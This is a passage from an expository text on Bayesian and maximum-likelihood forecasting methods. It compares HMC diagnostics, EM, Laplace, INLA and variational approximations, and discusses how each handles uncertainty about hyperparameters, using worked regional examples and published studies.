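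The user or the program has to choose the length and number of steps. Long steps cause large errors and many rejections, while short ones use computing time without getting far. A path with too few steps ends near its start, and one with too many may double back. The No-U-Turn sampler, which Stan uses, tunes the step size during warm-up and stops each path when it begins to turn back. The work per useful draw grows much more slowly with the number of unknowns than it does for a sampler that takes undirected random steps.

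HMC needs slopes, so it cannot draw hidden regimes. The program sums over them with the forward pass and samples only the continuous parameters.

### The funnel and the non-centred form

The sampler uses one step size for the whole posterior, and in models with group effects there may be no size that works everywhere. Given τ, each θⱼ in the regional example has a posterior standard deviation of 4τ/√(τ² + 16), which is 3.7 when τ is 10 and 0.1 when τ is 0.1. Plotted against log τ, the plausible values of θⱼ form a funnel that is wide where τ is large and narrows to a neck where τ is small. Steps suited to the wide part are too long for the neck, so the sampler either fails there or never enters it. A chain that never enters the neck can show no obvious problem, but it misses the small values of τ, so forecasts built from it overstate the differences between groups.

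The *non-centred form* changes the quantities that the program samples:

zⱼ ~ N(0, 1) and θⱼ = μ + τzⱼ

The model is the same, but the sampler now draws zⱼ, whose posterior standard deviation given τ is 4/√(τ² + 16). This falls only from 1.0 at τ = 0.1 to 0.37 at τ = 10, so one step size can work for both.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, fitted the eight-schools data with both the centred form, which samples θⱼ directly, and the non-centred form, using cautious settings. The centred form's 4,000 draws were equivalent to only 67 independent draws for the centre of τ's distribution and 82 for its tails, and the sampler failed repeatedly at small values of τ. The non-centred form ran without warnings.

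The centred form works better when each group has plenty of data. If the standard error were 0.1 instead of 4, the standard deviation of zⱼ would fall from 0.71 at τ = 0.1 to 0.01 at τ = 10, creating a new funnel, while the standard deviation of θⱼ would stay close to 0.1. In the experiments reported in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013), the non-centred form became the more efficient one as the data grew noisier. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida recommend starting with the non-centred form for groups with little data and mixing the two forms if groups differ greatly in size. In normal models, one can also integrate out the θⱼ and sample only μ and τ, which removes the funnel.

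### Signs that a run has failed

A failed sampler still returns thousands of plausible-looking draws, without the poor likelihood that often signals a failed maximum-likelihood search. The user therefore has to check for failure, and the basic precaution is to run at least four chains from scattered starting points and compare them.

R-hat measures whether the chains agree:

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + D/W)

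where N is the number of draws per chain, D the variance of the chain averages and W the average variance within a chain. It approaches 1 as the chains come to cover the same distribution. Programs first cut each chain in half, because chains that all drift in the same direction can have equal averages. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) shows a case where R-hat is 1 for whole chains and 1.56 after splitting.

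Vehtari and colleagues recommend using a sample only if R-hat is below 1.01, rather than accepting values up to 1.1 as the old rule did. In their simulations with one displaced chain, the old limit detected a shift only when it reached a full standard deviation, while the new one detected a shift one-third that size. Their version of R-hat replaces the draws with ranks to handle heavy tails, and repeats the calculation on distances from the median to detect a chain with the wrong spread.

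The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity as well as the simulation's correlated draws do. It equals the total number of draws divided by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), where ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart. Vehtari and colleagues recommend more than 400, and calculate a separate figure for the tails. That is a minimum for trusting the diagnostics, and a forecast interval may need far more. In the regional example with flat priors, each end of the 95 per cent interval would have a simulation standard error of nearly 3 points with 400 independent draws and about 0.9 with 4,000.

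A *divergent transition* is an HMC path whose energy error exceeds a set limit because the steps were too long for the local shape of the posterior. Plotting the divergent draws against τ shows whether they cluster at small values, as they would in a funnel. If they do, changing the form of the model usually helps more than running the chains longer. Poor starting points can also cause divergences. In *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), 11 to 22 per cent of the draws were divergent even in non-centred form, because the chains started far in the tail of the prior. Starting them at the prior median cut the number roughly tenfold. For comparison, in the epidemic models for two Californian counties in *Gaussian process priors with Markov properties for effective reproduction number inference* (2025), every chain had fewer than five divergent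 draws.

All these checks can miss a region of parameter space that no chain entered. *Simulation-based calibration* tests the sampler on problems with known answers. It draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, fits the model, and records the rank of each true value among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be evenly spread. The method requires many fits and a prior that can be sampled, which excludes flat priors on an unlimited range.

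### Label switching

Regime labels are arbitrary, so if the prior is the same for every regime, the posterior of a two-regime model has two identical peaks, and that of a four-regime model has 24. Chains that settle on different peaks produce a large R-hat even though the peaks describe the economy identically. If a chain jumps between the peaks of a two-regime model, each label covers recessions in some draws and expansions in others, so both regimes appear to have the same average growth.

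Sorting the regimes in each draw by average growth, as with bootstrap refits, can remedy label switching, as can building that order into the prior. Quantities that do not depend on the labels, such as the forecast, need no sorting. If R-hat is large for the labelled parameters but close to 1 for the forecast, label switching is the likely cause. If it is large for the forecast too, the chains may be at different peaks of the posterior, which correspond to different explanations of the data. HMC rarely crosses the low-probability region between such peaks, so the share of chains at each peak is a poor estimate of its probability.

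### Checking the model against data

A sampler can explore the posterior perfectly even when the model is bad. A *prior predictive check* helps detect a bad model by simulating data from the prior alone to see whether they look possible. With the half-Cauchy prior of scale 10, about 6 per cent of simulated firms have a between-group spread above 100 points, which is absurd for annual sales growth. With the half-normal prior of the same scale, only 0.3 per cent have a spread above even 30 points. The two priors gave the same forecast interval for the sixth region, but the half-Cauchy's tail would matter more with less data.

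A *posterior predictive check* simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. In the regional example, it can test whether the fourth region's −3 is too far from the rest to fit a normal distribution of regional effects. The −3 lies 1.55 sample standard deviations from the average of the five regions. Simulating new sets of five regions from the posterior produces an outlier at least that extreme 28 per cent of the time, so the −3 is no reason to doubt the model, although a check on five observations could detect only a gross misfit.

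## What each fit costs, and the faster approximations

Either fit of the five regions takes a fraction of a second. In larger models, or for a forecaster who updates every day, computing time can rule a method out. For EM it is roughly

refits × starting points × iterations × time per iteration

and for MCMC

refits × (chains × warm-up sweeps + independent draws needed × k) × time per sweep

where k is the number of correlated draws worth one independent draw. Each new forecast date needs a refit, and so does each bootstrap sample. People's time comes on top: someone has to write the model, choose starting values or priors, and check that the fit worked. An elicited prior adds the experts' time.

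### A single point estimate

EM usually wins easily if a point estimate is all the forecaster wants. Rydén simulated 1,000 observations from a hidden Markov model, as statisticians call a regime model like Hamilton's. The three regimes had means of −2, 0 and 2 and the same noise, with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.5 the regimes are easy to tell apart. At σ = 1.5 they overlap so much that a plot of the distribution shows no sign of three groups. The overlap hides information, and EM slows down accordingly:

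| σ | EM convergence factor | Iterations to cut the error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | about 6 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | about 60 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | about 230 |

Gibbs sampling slowed in the same way. For the mean of the middle regime, k rose from 1.3 at σ = 0.5 to 13 at σ = 1. Because the posterior variance was also 14 times larger, the sampler needed about 150 times as many sweeps to estimate the posterior mean with the same absolute error. A longer series would not have reduced k, just as more regions would not speed up EM. At σ = 1.5 the regime labels also began to switch.

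One Gibbs sweep takes about as long as one EM iteration, since both spend most of their time passing through the series, but Gibbs sampling needs many more sweeps than EM needs iterations. At σ = 1, an EM fit took about 3 seconds, while the 11,000 sweeps of the Gibbs run took about 9 minutes.

### Intervals reverse the order

Rydén then computed a 90 per cent interval for the middle regime's mean at σ = 1. He used 661 bootstrap samples, chosen to keep the simulation error in the upper limit to about 5 per cent of that limit's distance from the centre. Refitting the model to all of them took 2,177 seconds. For the Gibbs sampler, k was about 5.5 for this limit, so equal precision required about 3,700 draws. With 1,000 warm-up sweeps added, they would take about 237 seconds, a ninth of the time. The intervals were similar, at −0.10 to 0.15 from the bootstrap and −0.13 to 0.14 from the Gibbs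 sampler.

The computer was a 2.66 GHz Pentium 4 running Matlab, so the times in seconds are out of date. The ratio is more useful, because both methods ran on the same machine in the same language, but it also varies. For the median of the same parameter, k was 12 instead of 5.5. A looser EM tolerance would have made the bootstrap faster, and several starting points per refit would have made it slower. Modern multicore machines also narrow the gap, because bootstrap refits can run in parallel, whereas each parallel chain has to repeat the warm-up. On eight cores, the bootstrap would take about 272 seconds and the chains about 74.

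A third option, observed information, takes almost no extra computation. It gives an interval directly from the fitted model if the estimates are roughly normal, and Rydén's plots showed that the 661 bootstrap estimates were. That interval would probably have been good enough here, though the same method allowed negative variances for the five regions.

Gibbs sampling saved 32 minutes of computing, but an analyst could easily spend that long writing and checking the sampler. Gibbs sampling also needed a preliminary run to estimate k, while the bootstrap only reuses the EM code. Rydén considers the choice partly a matter of taste, between letting the computer run longer and doing more of the analysis by hand.

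### Choosing the number of regimes

Fitting takes more computation when the number of regimes is unknown. A likelihood-ratio test normally compares the gain in log-likelihood from a larger model with a chi-squared distribution. That distribution does not apply here because, if the extra regime is not real, a range of parameter values describes the data equally well. Rydén therefore bootstrapped the test, using 1,700 daily returns on the S&P 500 from the 1950s. He simulated 200 series from the smaller model, fitted both models to each series from 50 starting points, and counted how often the gain in log-likelihood exceeded the gain in the real data.

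Testing two regimes against three took about 100 hours and gave a p-value of 0.005. Testing three against four took about 262 hours and gave 0.035. The Bayesian alternative, reversible jump MCMC, treats the number of regimes as unknown and repeatedly proposes splitting one regime into two or merging two into one. A run of 100,000 sweeps took about 19 hours and gave probabilities of 43 per cent for two regimes, 49 per cent for three and 7 per cent for four.

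The Bayesian run was about 19 times faster than the two tests together, but their results differ. The test firmly rejects two regimes, while the posterior gives two almost the same probability as three. The posterior probabilities also depend on the priors for the regimes' parameters, and Rydén warns that this influence can be hard to understand. The sampler was also harder to build, and even after some tuning it accepted only 2.3 per cent of the proposed splits and merges. A forecaster who needs to choose the number of regimes, but not measure the uncertainty in that choice, can fit each candidate by EM and compare likelihoods with a penalty for extra parameters.

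EM loses its advantage altogether if the E-step needs MCMC. In Rydén's last example, the regimes were numbers of copies of stretches of DNA, and the measurements overlapped, which ruled out an exact E-step. Nineteen iterations of Monte Carlo EM used about 3.5 million simulated histories, while the Bayesian fit used 300,000 sweeps. After the 19 EM iterations, the estimated rates of some switches were still growing, because very brief visits to one regime let the model match individual measurements ever more closely. The prior in the Bayesian fit kept the rates from growing without limit.

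### Sweeps and useful draws

The time per sweep can grow quickly in large economic models. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together, each from the recent past of all of them. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues, 2026) adds a latent layer to the VAR for data such as recession dates, bank failures and interest rates stuck at their lower bound. With 100 observations of 10 series, three of which needed the latent layer, 100 sweeps took just under 2 seconds. With 750 observations of 30 series, nine of which needed it, 100 sweeps took 42 seconds, so a run of 2,000 sweeps took 14 minutes.

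Those figures are for HMC, which was faster per sweep than the competing method in every design. The competing method draws the latent values independently, by proposing values and rejecting those that do not fit. With 750 observations, it never finished within an hour. But Chan and colleagues point out that time per sweep differs from time per useful draw. For their HMC draws, k lay between 1.4 and 6.1, so the competing method produced useful draws faster in some of the small designs.

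### Posterior-mode fitting

The fastest Bayesian fit finds only the posterior mode, which EM or BFGS can compute in about the same time as the maximum-likelihood estimate. The prior can keep estimates away from absurd values, which is often why people use one.

The fit loses all uncertainty about the hyperparameters. With a half-normal prior of scale 10 on τ, the posterior mode for the five regions is τ = 3.1, slightly below the maximum-likelihood estimate of 3.3. The plug-in forecast for the sixth region then has a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 12, whereas averaging over the posterior under the same prior gave −9 to 21. Adding a prior therefore does not by itself make a forecast interval account for uncertainty about the hyperparameters, and here it made the interval slightly narrower than the maximum-likelihood one.

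Many business forecasters use such a fit without knowing it. *Uncertainty Intervals*, a page in the guide to Facebook's forecasting package Prophet, explains that the package finds a posterior mode by default, which takes seconds, and runs MCMC only on request, which takes minutes. The default intervals allow for future trend changes and noise, but not for uncertainty about the seasonal pattern. A retailer with two years of data therefore gets a December forecast whose intervals ignore any error in the estimated Christmas peak. Full sampling adds this uncertainty, but the intervals still assume that the trend will change as often and as sharply as in the past, so the page warns users not to expect accurate coverage.

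For small models, speed is a weak reason to stop at the mode instead of sampling the full posterior. In *Methods of Estimations and Predictions*, part of the guide to Orbit, another forecasting package, full sampling of an exponential-smoothing model with yearly seasonality takes 0.6 seconds. That run keeps only 400 draws, too few to meet the minimum Vehtari and colleagues recommend, but ten times as many would still take only a few seconds.

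### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation adds a measure of spread to the mode. It replaces the logarithm of a density with a parabola that has the same peak and the same curvature there, which amounts to replacing the density with a normal distribution. An integral over one latent quantity then becomes

∫ exp(g(θ)) dθ ≈ exp(g(θ̂)) × √(2π / −g″(θ̂))

where θ̂ is the value at which g is highest and g″ is its second derivative. With many latent quantities, a matrix of second derivatives takes the place of g″. The method needs one optimisation and one set of derivatives instead of thousands of draws, but it misses skewness, long tails and any second peak.

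Forecasters use the Laplace approximation in two places. Applied to the latent layer, it gives an approximate marginal likelihood for models without a closed-form integral, such as those with logistic curves, and works well if each group has plenty of data. Applied to the hyperparameters, it can fail badly. For the five regions with flat priors, the posterior of τ peaks at 4.2, and the curvature there implies a standard deviation of 2.8. The resulting normal distribution puts the chance that τ exceeds 10 at 2 per cent, when the true figure is 19 per cent. It also extends below zero, where τ cannot go.

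The accuracy of the approximation depends heavily on the choice of scale. Applying the same approximation to log τ rules out negative values of τ and correctly puts 19 per cent of the probability above 10. But it gives almost no probability to values of τ below 1, which have a true probability of 6 per cent.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Finite Element Models using Modal Statistical Information* (Sedehi, Papadimitriou and Katafygiotis, 2022) combines the Laplace approximation with EM to infer the stiffness of a two-storey frame from three simulated sets of vibration data. The method summarises the evidence about stiffness from each data set as a normal distribution, then uses EM to estimate the mean and variance across data sets, much as in the regional model. This took 26 seconds, while MCMC with 100,000 draws took 2,186 seconds.

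Sedehi and colleagues caution that the 84-fold gap depends on their settings, because the time for EM varies with the tolerance and the time for MCMC with the number of draws. They chose both to give similar accuracy, but if a tenth of the draws had been enough, the gap would have been about eightfold. MCMC also gave somewhat larger variances than EM. They attribute this to their EM method ignoring uncertainty about the hyperparameters, which is substantial with only three data sets.

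### INLA

Integrated nested Laplace approximations (INLA) keep the uncertainty about the hyperparameters and still avoid sampling. The method applies to models whose latent layer is normal given the hyperparameters, and proceeds in three steps:

1. For one set of hyperparameter values, approximate the distribution of the latent layer given the data, and use it to compute the approximate posterior density of those values.
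2. Repeat this over a grid of hyperparameter values.
3. Average the results for each latent quantity over the grid, weighted by the posterior density.

In the regional model the first step is exact, so INLA reduces to the numerical integration over τ in the previous section. Much of its speed in large models comes from working with matrices that are mostly zeros, because most latent quantities depend directly on only a few others. Its main limit is the size of the grid. With five values per hyperparameter, two hyperparameters give 25 combinations and ten give nearly 10 million, so programs switch to a sparser set of points as the number grows. The standard output describes each unknown separately, so forecasting a total across regions takes extra work to obtain the joint distribution.

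A faster variant fixes the hyperparameters. Rodriguez Taborda and Cardona-Jiménez (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Quantile Regression via EM and INLA*, estimate them by EM, using INLA within each iteration and once more at the end. Their models predict a chosen percentile of the outcome for data with two levels of groups. With 600 observations, their method took 5 to 13 seconds, HMC took 145 to 280, and a non-Bayesian EM program took less than 2. The estimated effects of the predictors were about equally accurate. With 400,000 observations, their method took 45 to 140 seconds.

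The comparison is not entirely fair to HMC. In one of the four simulated settings, a few of its 25 runs went badly wrong, and Rodriguez Taborda and Cardona-Jiménez kept those results, arguing that a real user would face the same time limit. HMC estimated the between-group spread better in the setting where the noise varied most. The true spread at the first level was 8, and for the middle three percentiles the typical error was about 2 with HMC and about 5 with the new method. The non-Bayesian program estimated the spread as zero. The new method never gives an exact zero, but that is little reassurance, because EM did not reach zero in the regional example even when zero was the right answer.

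The intervals were far worse than the point estimates. Nominal 95 per cent intervals for the predictors' effects covered the true values only 29 to 55 per cent of the time. This is partly because the hyperparameters are fixed, but also because the model uses an error distribution chosen for convenience and the final run treats the weights that EM gave to individual observations as known. A correction based on how much the fit's errors vary between groups raised coverage to between 89 and 98 per cent. It needed one pass through the data, while a bootstrap with similar results needed 200 refits.

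### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation. It picks a family of simple distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior, using the identity

log p(y) = E[log p(y, u) − log q(u)] + KL(q ‖ posterior)

where u stands for all the unknowns, the expectation is over q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side does not depend on q, so raising the first term on the right brings q closer to the posterior. The most common family treats blocks of unknowns as independent. The algorithm then updates one block at a time, averaging over the current distributions of the others, and usually settles after tens or hundreds of rounds. EM is the special case in which q gives the hyperparameters a single value.

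The independence assumption ignores dependence between blocks, which usually makes the distributions too narrow. This happens because the divergence penalises q heavily for giving probability to values that the posterior excludes, but hardly at all for missing values that the posterior allows. If two normally distributed unknowns have a correlation of 0.9, the approximation gives each a standard deviation only 44 per cent of the true one.

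For the regions, the updates can be solved by hand when the θⱼ, μ and τ have separate blocks. This approximation cannot represent the funnel and concentrates on its wide part, so it gives τ below 4 a probability of 3 per cent, when the true figure is 33 per cent.

| Fit, with flat priors | Central value of τ | 95% range for τ | Probability that τ exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 5.5 | 0.4 to 22 | 19% |
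| Posterior mode | 3.3 | none | none |
| Laplace, applied to τ | 4.2 | −1.4 to 9.7 | 2% |
| Laplace, applied to log τ | 6.0 | 2.0 to 18 | 19% |
| Variational | 7.2 | 3.9 to 19 | 21% |

The variational forecast interval for the sixth region, −13 to 25, is still close to the exact −14 to 26, because large values of τ determine the endpoints. But the variational probability of negative growth there is 23 per cent instead of 17, so an approximation can be good enough for one forecast and poor for another from the same model.

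Variational inference is much faster than MCMC for large models. Bernardi, Bianchi and Bianco (2022), in *Variational inference for large Bayesian vector autoregressions*, simulated 360 months of data for 49 series. An MCMC fit took almost 60 minutes and their variational fit took 30 to 40 seconds, with coefficient estimates at least as close to the true values. That comparison concerned point estimates, though, and variational inference is most likely to err in the width of the posterior.

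### Many refits

Testing a forecasting method on past data multiplies the computing time by the number of forecast dates. Bernardi and colleagues forecast the returns of 30 US industries for 767 months under four priors. At 20 minutes per fit, the MCMC method would have needed 42 days, so they left it out of the forecast comparison. Their variational method was more than 100 times faster and would need less than half a day. Without MCMC forecasts to compare against, we cannot tell from their results how much accuracy the approximation lost.

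Forecasters can avoid some of this work. EM can start from the previous month's estimates, which usually saves iterations, and HMC can reuse the step size from an earlier fit. A forecaster can also re-estimate the hyperparameters once a quarter and update only the latent layer in between. In a model with a hidden trend or regime, that update takes one forward step per stored hyperparameter draw. Graphics processors can run hundreds of chains at once, but they help less with the warm-up, which every chain has to complete.

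Amortised inference does most of the computation up front. It draws many sets of hyperparameters from the prior, simulates data from each, and trains a neural network to predict the posterior from the data. A new data set then needs only one pass through the network. This can reduce total computation for a firm that applies the same model to thousands of products, but not for one that fits a model once. The results can be badly wrong if the real data look unlike anything in the simulations.

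## When the two fits give different forecasts and when they agree

With a flat prior, averaging over the hyperparameters tripled the width of the regional forecast interval. In many larger data sets, averaging hardly changes the forecast, so the extra computing is wasted. The two forecasts differ most when maximum likelihood estimates a spread to be exactly zero.

### A spread of zero

Suppose the firm's five growth figures stay the same but their standard errors are 6 points instead of 4. Their average squared deviation is still 26.8, but the sampling variance is now 36. Subtracting 36 from 26.8 gives a negative number, so the likelihood peaks at the smallest value allowed, τ = 0.

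The plug-in forecast for the sixth region is then N(6, 0), which means growth of 6 per cent with no uncertainty. Many programs add the standard error of the mean, which gives an interval from 0.7 to 11.3, but this still assumes that all regions share one growth rate. The estimates for the existing regions also give no weight to each region's own figure, so the fourth region, which reported −3, gets the same estimate of 6 as the others.

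The data do not justify this certainty. The likelihood at τ = 4 is still 71 per cent of its maximum, and the likelihood-based 95 per cent interval for τ runs from 0 to 9.9. With the half-normal prior of scale 10 and a flat prior on μ, a full Bayesian fit gives a very different forecast:

| Standard errors of 6 points | Plug-in | Full Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Central value of τ | 0 | 3.6 |
| 95% interval for the sixth region | 6 to 6 | −8 to 20 |
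| Probability of negative growth there | 0% | 13% |
| Estimate for the fourth region | 6 | 3.2 |

Maximum likelihood often estimates the spread between groups as zero when the groups are few and noisy. If the true spread is 4 and the standard errors are 6, the estimate is zero in 52 per cent of samples of five regions, 21 per cent of samples of 20 and 6 per cent of samples of 50. A forecast with zero variance has a log score of minus infinity unless the outcome equals it exactly, and one such miss makes the average score minus infinity too.

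Defenders of maximum likelihood have two replies. The first is to use *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), but it also estimates the spread as zero here. REML averages over μ before maximising, so it divides the sum of squares by four instead of five, as the flat-prior posterior does, and 134/4 = 33.5 is still below 36. Across repeated samples of five regions with a true spread of 4, REML lowers the share of zero estimates only from 52 to 40 per cent.

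The second reply is penalised likelihood. In 2013, Yeojin Chung and colleagues proposed adding log τ to the log-likelihood. This term falls to minus infinity as τ approaches zero, so the estimate is always above zero. In the regional example with the larger standard errors, the estimate is τ = 4.6, where the likelihood is 62 per cent of its maximum. The plug-in interval runs from −3 to 15, which is still narrower than the Bayesian one. The penalty is equivalent to a prior density proportional to τ, so the estimate is a posterior mode, even though the forecaster never has to write down a prior.

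### Intervals that treat estimates as known

Plug-in intervals are also too narrow when the estimated spread is well above zero. The size of the error depends heavily on the number of groups. To see this, return to standard errors of 4 points and imagine larger firms whose regional figures have the same average, 6, and the same average squared deviation, 26.8. Maximum likelihood gives all of them the same forecast, but the posterior predictive interval, again with the half-normal prior, narrows towards it:

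| Number of regions | Plug-in 95% interval | Posterior predictive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.4 to 12.4 | −9 to 21 |
| 20 | −0.4 to 12.4 | −2.2 to 14.2 |
| 50 | −0.4 to 12.4 | −1.1 to 13.1 |

With 20 regions, the Bayesian interval is 28 per cent wider than the plug-in interval. With 50 regions it is 11 per cent wider, a difference that many forecasters would ignore.

The error can be even smaller when the target is the current level of a series with a long record. Since June 2010, Statistics Netherlands has used a state-space model for its official monthly unemployment figures. The monthly sample is small, and the office considered the direct estimate of national unemployment, with a standard error of about 4 per cent, too volatile to publish. The model combines data from five groups of households, each at a different stage of a series of interviews, and separates the trend and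 seasonal pattern from survey error. Its reported standard errors are 24 per cent smaller than those of the direct estimates, but the Kalman filter used to calculate them treats the estimated hyperparameters as known.

Bollineni-Balabay, van den Brakel and Palm (2016), in *State Space Time Series Modelling of the Dutch Labour Force Survey*, measured the resulting error by simulation. They took the fitted model as the truth, generated 50,000 artificial series, re-estimated the hyperparameters on each, and recorded how far the estimated unemployment figures fell from the true ones. They then compared the actual mean squared error with the one that the filter reports, and tested two bootstrap corrections. In one version of the model, the reported figure was wrong by these percentages:

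| Length of series | Uncorrected filter | Rodriguez–Ruiz bootstrap | Pfeffermann–Tiller bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | −7.1% | −9.8% | +4.4% |
| 80 months | −2.1% | −7.3% | +4.9% |
| 114 months | −2.4% | −6.4% | +3.3% |
| 200 months | −1.3% | −4.9% | +6.3% |

Without a correction, the model understates the mean squared error by 7 per cent. This makes the standard error only 3.6 per cent too small, so a nominal 95 per cent interval covers about 94 per cent of outcomes if errors are normal. The actual survey record had 114 months, and Bollineni-Balabay and colleagues conclude that the model's standard errors, after a correction, are still about 22 per cent smaller than those of the direct survey estimates. They did not run a full Bayesian fit, but with so little hyperparameter uncertainty, averaging over it could hardly have changed the intervals.

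The Dutch error is smaller than the regional one partly because the hyperparameters affect an estimate of current unemployment only through the weights that the filter gives to new and old data. Near the best weights, a small mistake barely increases the estimate's error. In the forecast for a sixth region, τ² is the main source of variance, so any mistake in τ directly changes the width of the interval.

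Neither bootstrap correction reliably fixed the understatement. The Rodriguez–Ruiz method, which applies the refitted hyperparameters to the original data, made it worse at every length. The Pfeffermann–Tiller method, which works with the artificial data throughout, overshot. That is the safer direction, but at 200 months the method's error was several times larger than the one it was meant to correct. A variant of this method that resamples observed errors instead of drawing them from a normal distribution came closer at 80 and 114 months, with errors of 1.4 and 1.9 per cent, but it overshot by 26 per cent at 48 months.

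A third correction draws hyperparameters from a normal distribution around their estimates. It failed whenever one of the variances was close to zero, because the information matrix then had no usable inverse. This happened often, since the estimated variances for changes in the seasonal pattern and in the differences between interview groups fell into two clusters across the simulated series, one of them near zero. Estimating both variances also distorted the estimates of other variances.

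### Trend variances that pile up at zero

Economists call this clustering the *pile-up problem*, and it is most troublesome for slow trends. Suppose an economy's annualized quarterly growth equals a trend plus noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The trend takes a random step each quarter with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Over 100 quarters it would typically move by about 1.2 points, enough to matter for a long-range forecast.

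Maximum likelihood often misses this movement. To see why, split the series into waves that complete 1, 2, 3 and more half-cycles over the sample, and let zₖ be the size of the k-th wave relative to what noise alone would typically produce. In a long series, the estimated variance of the trend's steps is zero, to a close approximation, when

z₁² + z₂²/4 + z₃²/9 + … < 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64

If the trend is constant, each zₖ² averages 1, so the left side averages 1.64 too. But the first wave dominates the sum, and its size varies greatly by chance and is usually below its average, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is zero about 66 per cent of the time under a constant trend. In the example, the moving trend raises the average of z₁² to 2.6, but the estimate is still zero in about 41 per cent of samples. A zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that the trend is constant, because it is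 only about 1.6 times as likely under a constant trend as under this moving one.

The plug-in forecast nevertheless treats the estimate of zero as the true value. It estimates the current trend by weighting all 25 years equally and has a standard error of 0.3 points. A forecaster who knew the true size of the steps would give recent quarters more weight and report a standard error of 0.6 points.

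The best-known case is the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term interest rate, after inflation, at which the economy would neither overheat nor slump. Central banks want to know how it moves, but nobody observes it. In 2003, Thomas Laubach and John Williams modelled it as the sum of two drifting parts, one tied to the economy's trend growth and the other covering everything else. Maximum likelihood tends to put the variances of these drifts too close to zero, which would make the natural rate almost constant.

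Laubach and Williams therefore used James Stock and Mark Watson's 1998 method. It tests whether a trend is constant, then picks the step size for which the observed test statistic would be the median result. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, unless the true step size is so close to zero that no estimate can fall below it. Laubach and Williams then held the resulting variance ratios fixed while estimating the remaining parameters by maximum likelihood, so their approach corrects the point estimate but doesn't include its uncertainty.

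Later Bayesian versions put priors on the drift variances and average over those variances, so their intervals include uncertainty about how quickly the natural rate moves. But where the likelihood is as flat as in the example above, the estimate depends largely on the prior, and a prior that puts more weight on larger steps makes the estimated natural rate move more. A forecaster who uses such a model should fit it under at least two priors and report how far the estimates differ.

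### The dispute over models with few groups

Political scientists have argued about how much of this trouble maximum likelihood can avoid. They often combine surveys from a few countries to test whether a feature of a country, such as its trade balance, affects its citizens' opinions. In *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?*, Stegmueller (2013) compared maximum likelihood with a Bayesian fit on simulated surveys, the smallest with 500 people in each of five countries. He concluded that with fewer than about 20 countries, maximum likelihood gave biased estimates of country effects and intervals that were much too narrow, and he recommended Bayesian estimation.

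In *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters* (2021), Elff, Heisig and colleagues reran the simulations and rejected the first finding. Stegmueller had used 1,000 simulated data sets per design and the same random seed, 12345, for every design, so the same chance deviations recurred across designs and looked like systematic bias. The pattern disappeared once each design had its own seed. In theory, too, maximum likelihood gives unbiased estimates of such effects in linear models under fairly general conditions, whatever the number of groups.

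The second finding held up, but Elff and colleagues traced it to two choices that are easy to change. Maximum likelihood underestimates the spread between countries when there are few of them, which REML largely corrects. The usual interval also comes from a normal distribution, as though the spread were known. They replaced this with a t-distribution with m − l − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of groups and l the number of group-level predictors. Five countries and one predictor leave three degrees of freedom, which makes the interval 62 per cent wider. In 5,000 simulations per design, the worst coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals was:

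| Estimate | Interval based on | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Normal distribution | 77% |
| REML | Normal distribution | 86% |
| Maximum likelihood | t-distribution | 91% |
| REML | t-distribution | about 95% |

They also re-examined Stegmueller's real example, a study of support for the European Union among 10,777 people in 14 countries. Maximum likelihood with normal intervals had shown clear effects of trade balance and inflation, while the Bayesian intervals included zero. REML with nine degrees of freedom gave intervals almost identical to the Bayesian ones.

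The reply is convincing for this type of model, though the simulated data were well behaved, and REML may do worse with more complicated structures. Several popular programs still use maximum likelihood and normal intervals by default, so Stegmueller's warning applies to many published results. For the more complicated structural equation models, an earlier simulation study had recommended 50 to 100 countries. *How few countries will do?* repeated that study with Bayesian estimation and found that about 20 were enough.

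The same repairs work for the five regions when the standard errors are 4 points. REML gives τ² = 17.5, and uncertainty about μ adds 33.5/5 = 6.7 to the forecast variance. A t-distribution with four degrees of freedom then gives a 95 per cent interval of −8 to 20 for the sixth region, close to the −9 to 21 from the Bayesian fit with a half-normal prior. The repairs fail when the standard errors are 6 points. REML then estimates τ as zero, which removes the variation between regions from the forecast variance. The t-distribution's wider tails don't make up for this, and the interval runs only from −1 to 13, compared with −8 to 20 for the Bayesian fit.

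Leaving out the groups is worse than either default. Browne and Draper estimate the average mathematics score of London schoolchildren. Treating the pupils as a simple random sample gives a standard error of 0.22, but allowing for similarity within schools nearly doubles it to 0.43. A nominal 95 per cent interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true average about 68 per cent of the time.

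### Weights in forecast ensembles

The comparisons so far concern intervals and simulated data. Weather forecasters have compared EM and MCMC on forecasts of real outcomes, using a method called Bayesian model averaging. It combines several models in the mixture

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ N(y | fₖ, σₖ²)

where fₖ is the forecast of model k, possibly after correcting its bias, wₖ is its weight, and σₖ describes its typical error. The latent layer records which model was the best on each occasion. Despite the method's name, forecasters usually estimate the weights and variances by maximum likelihood with EM.

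On 48-hour forecasts of surface temperature and on river-flow forecasts from several models, EM and an MCMC sampler gave similar results. The length of the training record made no difference to this. The formula explains much of the agreement. If the variances are known, averaging the mixture over the posterior of the weights gives

∫ Σₖ wₖ N(y | fₖ, σₖ²) p(w | data) dw = Σₖ E[wₖ] N(y | fₖ, σₖ²)

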